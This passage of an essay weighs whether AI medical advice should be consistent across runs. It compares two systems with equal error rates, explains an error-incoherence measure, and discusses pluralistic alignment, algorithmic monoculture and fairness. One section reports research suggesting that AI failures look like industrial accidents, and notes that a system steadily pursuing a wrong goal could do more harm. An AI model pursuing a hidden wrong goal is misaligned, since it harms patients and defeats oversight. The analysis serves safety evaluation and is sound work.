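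The safety score is still an average. An agent with serious violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks. A hospital would also need the serious violations reported separately.

Safety and consistency did not improve together. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but agents that could complete a task still often did not complete it every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is good evidence that developers can make a system safer without making it more consistent, but the evidence comes from only two benchmarks, neither of them medical, and a language model judged the violations. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

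### Two systems with the same error rate

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system's errors fall on the same people each time. Suppose 1,000 patients need emergency care, and two systems each wrongly tell 10% of them to stay home. System A is wrong about the same 100 patients on every run. System B errs at random, with a 10% chance of being wrong about each patient on each run.

| Expected number of patients | System A | System B |
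|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice the first time they ask | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong advice both times, if they ask twice | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong advice at least once, if they ask five times | 100 | 410 |
| Wrong advice from a majority vote of five runs | 100 | 9 |

Two runs of System A always agree, while two runs of System B agree 82% of the time. If each patient asks once and follows the advice, this difference does not affect expected harm.

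System B is safer if someone checks its advice by running it again, because most of its errors disappear on the second run. System A is safer if patients ask every day and stop seeking help the first time they hear that they can stay at home. Over five days each system gives 500 wrong answers on average, but System B gives them to 410 people and System A to 100.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer errors like System A's, because a developer can fix a known weakness or keep the system away from the cases it gets wrong. That works only if someone can recognize those cases. If System A fails on everyone whose only symptom is a headache, a clinic can send those patients to a doctor. If the 100 patients have nothing obvious in common, System A's errors are harder to find than System B's, because rerunning the system never reveals them. A clinic also can't assume that consistent answers are correct,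 since consistency was a poor guide to correctness in small medical models.

System A also fails the same people every time they ask for help, and which people it fails may depend on an arbitrary choice of product. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on "model multiplicity", which found that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Another system with a 10% error rate might be right about all 100 of these patients and wrong about 100 others.

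### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, offers a way to measure the difference between System A and System B. The paper's split of error into bias, which repeats in every run, and variance, which changes, has a simple formula:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

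error-incoherence = total variance / total error

If a system gets a yes-or-no decision wrong with probability e, then in the squared-error version its squared bias is e² and its variance is e(1 − e), which add up to e. System A is always wrong about 100 patients and always right about the rest, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. System B has a 0.1 probability of being wrong about each patient, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09 and its error-incoherence is 0.9.

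A better model can have a higher error-incoherence, because the measure describes what kind of errors a system makes but not how many. If System B's error rate fell to 1% for every patient, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.99, even though it would make a tenth as many mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes related to AI risk. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

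Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split each science question's answers into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Programming tasks showed the same pattern when the researchers split the runs by number of actions. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so part of the variance there came from the prompt, not sampling.

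Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually reduced error-incoherence slightly, by much less than the natural difference between short and long answers.

The researchers infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Industrial accidents are safety failures, so this is a reason to take variance seriously. But a system that steadily pursued a wrong goal could do more damage and would still score perfectly on consistency. The models they tested are from 2025, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for medical advice. If it does, a second run is most likely to correct or introduce an error in difficult cases that take long reasoning.

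### Consistency without false certainty

A rule that rewards agreement between runs could encourage developers to hide close calls, for example by fixing the random seed. But a system can be consistent without claiming to be certain. When two treatments are reasonable, it could tell the patient on every run that the choice is close and explain the case for each.

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models reflect a range of human values, helps show when variation is useful. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues defined three forms of pluralistic alignment, which Chandak and colleagues summarize. The last column of the table adds what each form implies for repeated runs.

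| Form of pluralism | What the model does | Effect on runs with the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the full range of reasonable answers | They can all give the same range |
| Steerable | Adapts to a perspective on request | They can agree, as long as the perspective stays the same |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | They have to differ if the population is divided |

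Only distributional pluralism conflicts with consistency. Under this approach, if 55% of doctors would treat a patient and 45% would wait, 55% of runs should recommend treatment. That is useful for a researcher simulating a survey of doctors. It works badly for advice, because a patient who asks once gets only one of the two answers and can't tell that about half of doctors would disagree with it.

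The other two forms have drawbacks too. A list of reasonable options can leave a patient without the recommendation they wanted, and in an emergency it could delay care. Steerable advice requires a model that adapts to the patient's values, and Chandak and colleagues report that current models have a limited ability to do so.

### One model's advice for everyone

A consistent model can also spread its own preferences. If it becomes the default source of advice, patients everywhere get the same answer to questions that doctors disagree on. Chandak and colleagues point out that patients now encounter other views when they choose a doctor, seek a second opinion or have a team discuss their care. They also cite research in which doctors' beliefs about the right treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A model that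 always leaned towards aggressive treatment could therefore raise costs nationwide if people followed its advice.

Economists and philosophers study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains a simple case that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed in 2021. Two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared algorithm. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own. This is because two independent rankings contain more information than one shared ranking.

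Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the harm of firms sharing a hiring algorithm. Critics commonly object that anyone the algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job. They accept that sharing one algorithm can lose information, but say that combining several algorithms can recover it. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared a combined algorithm hired the best people, followed closely by firms with separate algorithms. Firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

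Their reply about jobs doesn't fit most medical advice, because when a model misses one patient's illness, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in return. They leave medicine to future work. If System A advised every clinic, a patient who sought a second opinion at another clinic would get the same mistake again, so all 100 errors would remain. Two independent advisers with the same error rate would both be wrong about only 10 of the 1,000 patients. Real advisers often make the same mistakes, so the benefit of a second opinion would be smaller.

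Hedden and Raghavan think the most convincing objection may be that monoculture slows learning. Suppose every doctor picks whichever treatment has had better results so far. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck early on, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. They proved that, given enough time, society is more likely to identify the better option if people learn in separate groups than if everyone sees the same results.

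They also note that a little randomness in people's choices can prevent this failure. A model's run-to-run variation might supply some of that randomness, but only if someone recorded which advice each patient followed and compared the outcomes, as in a clinical trial.

Making one model less consistent is a poor remedy for monoculture. A model that recommends aggressive treatment in 80% of runs still pushes every hospital that uses it in the same direction. Using several models with different leanings, or asking patients what they value, deals with the problem more directly.

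Similar-looking output doesn't prove monoculture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seem to make programmers' style more uniform while leaving their overall approaches to a problem diverse. To detect monoculture in medicine, researchers would have to compare recommendations rather than wording.

### Whether random differences can be fair

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness is a moral problem only in special circumstances, such as when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, so that a person can be arbitrarily excluded in many places at once. By this reasoning, System A would be more objectionable than System B if every clinic used it, because the same 100 people would lose out everywhere. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel favours having individual firms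 randomise some of their hiring decisions.

The philosopher John Broome, whom Hedden and Raghavan also discuss, makes a related argument. He holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving each of them an equal chance of it. A lottery for the last bed in an intensive care unit might be fair for this reason. But telling one patient about the better treatment takes nothing away from another, so scarcity can't justify leaving the quality of advice to chance.

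When reasonable people disagree about a treatment, they often do so because they value its effects differently. Advice that accounts for these values will vary from patient to patient, but there is no reason for it to vary when the same patient asks the same question twice.

Variation between runs can be useful when the user wants ideas instead of a decision. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of brainstorming, where a tool that produced the same list every time would be of little use. Someone who wants suggestions for healthy meals might prefer new ones each time, as long as every run avoids the foods they are allergic to.

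### Three narrower roles for consistency

These arguments support strict limits on dangerous answers more than strict limits on disagreement between answers. Consistency could still have a narrower role as a condition for trusting test results, a requirement for decisions that could cause serious harm, or a quality measure that developers report alongside accuracy.

To trust a test of an advice system, testers need to know how often each answer occurs and that the rate will be the same after the test. One good run is weak evidence about the next, which is the argument for requiring consistency, but testers who know the rates don't need every run to agree. A casino can predict its income from a roulette wheel although every spin is random. An unannounced model update threatens the value of a test more than random variation that the testers have already measured.

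A consistency requirement for high-harm decisions is mostly redundant where the right answer is known. If no more than 0.1% of answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong, two runs can disagree at most 0.2% of the time, so limiting wrong answers also limits inconsistency. A separate limit on inconsistency adds protection when changing course is itself harmful, as with stopping and restarting a blood thinner. It may also be worthwhile when an agent acts without human review. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

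Reporting consistency alongside accuracy is the least demanding option, and it would let a buyer tell System A from System B. Rabanser and colleagues go further and suggest that an organization could set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. They also warn that developers can game such metrics. For example, a fixed seed could give System B a perfect consistency score without making its advice more accurate. A buyer could detect this by repeating the test with different seeds.
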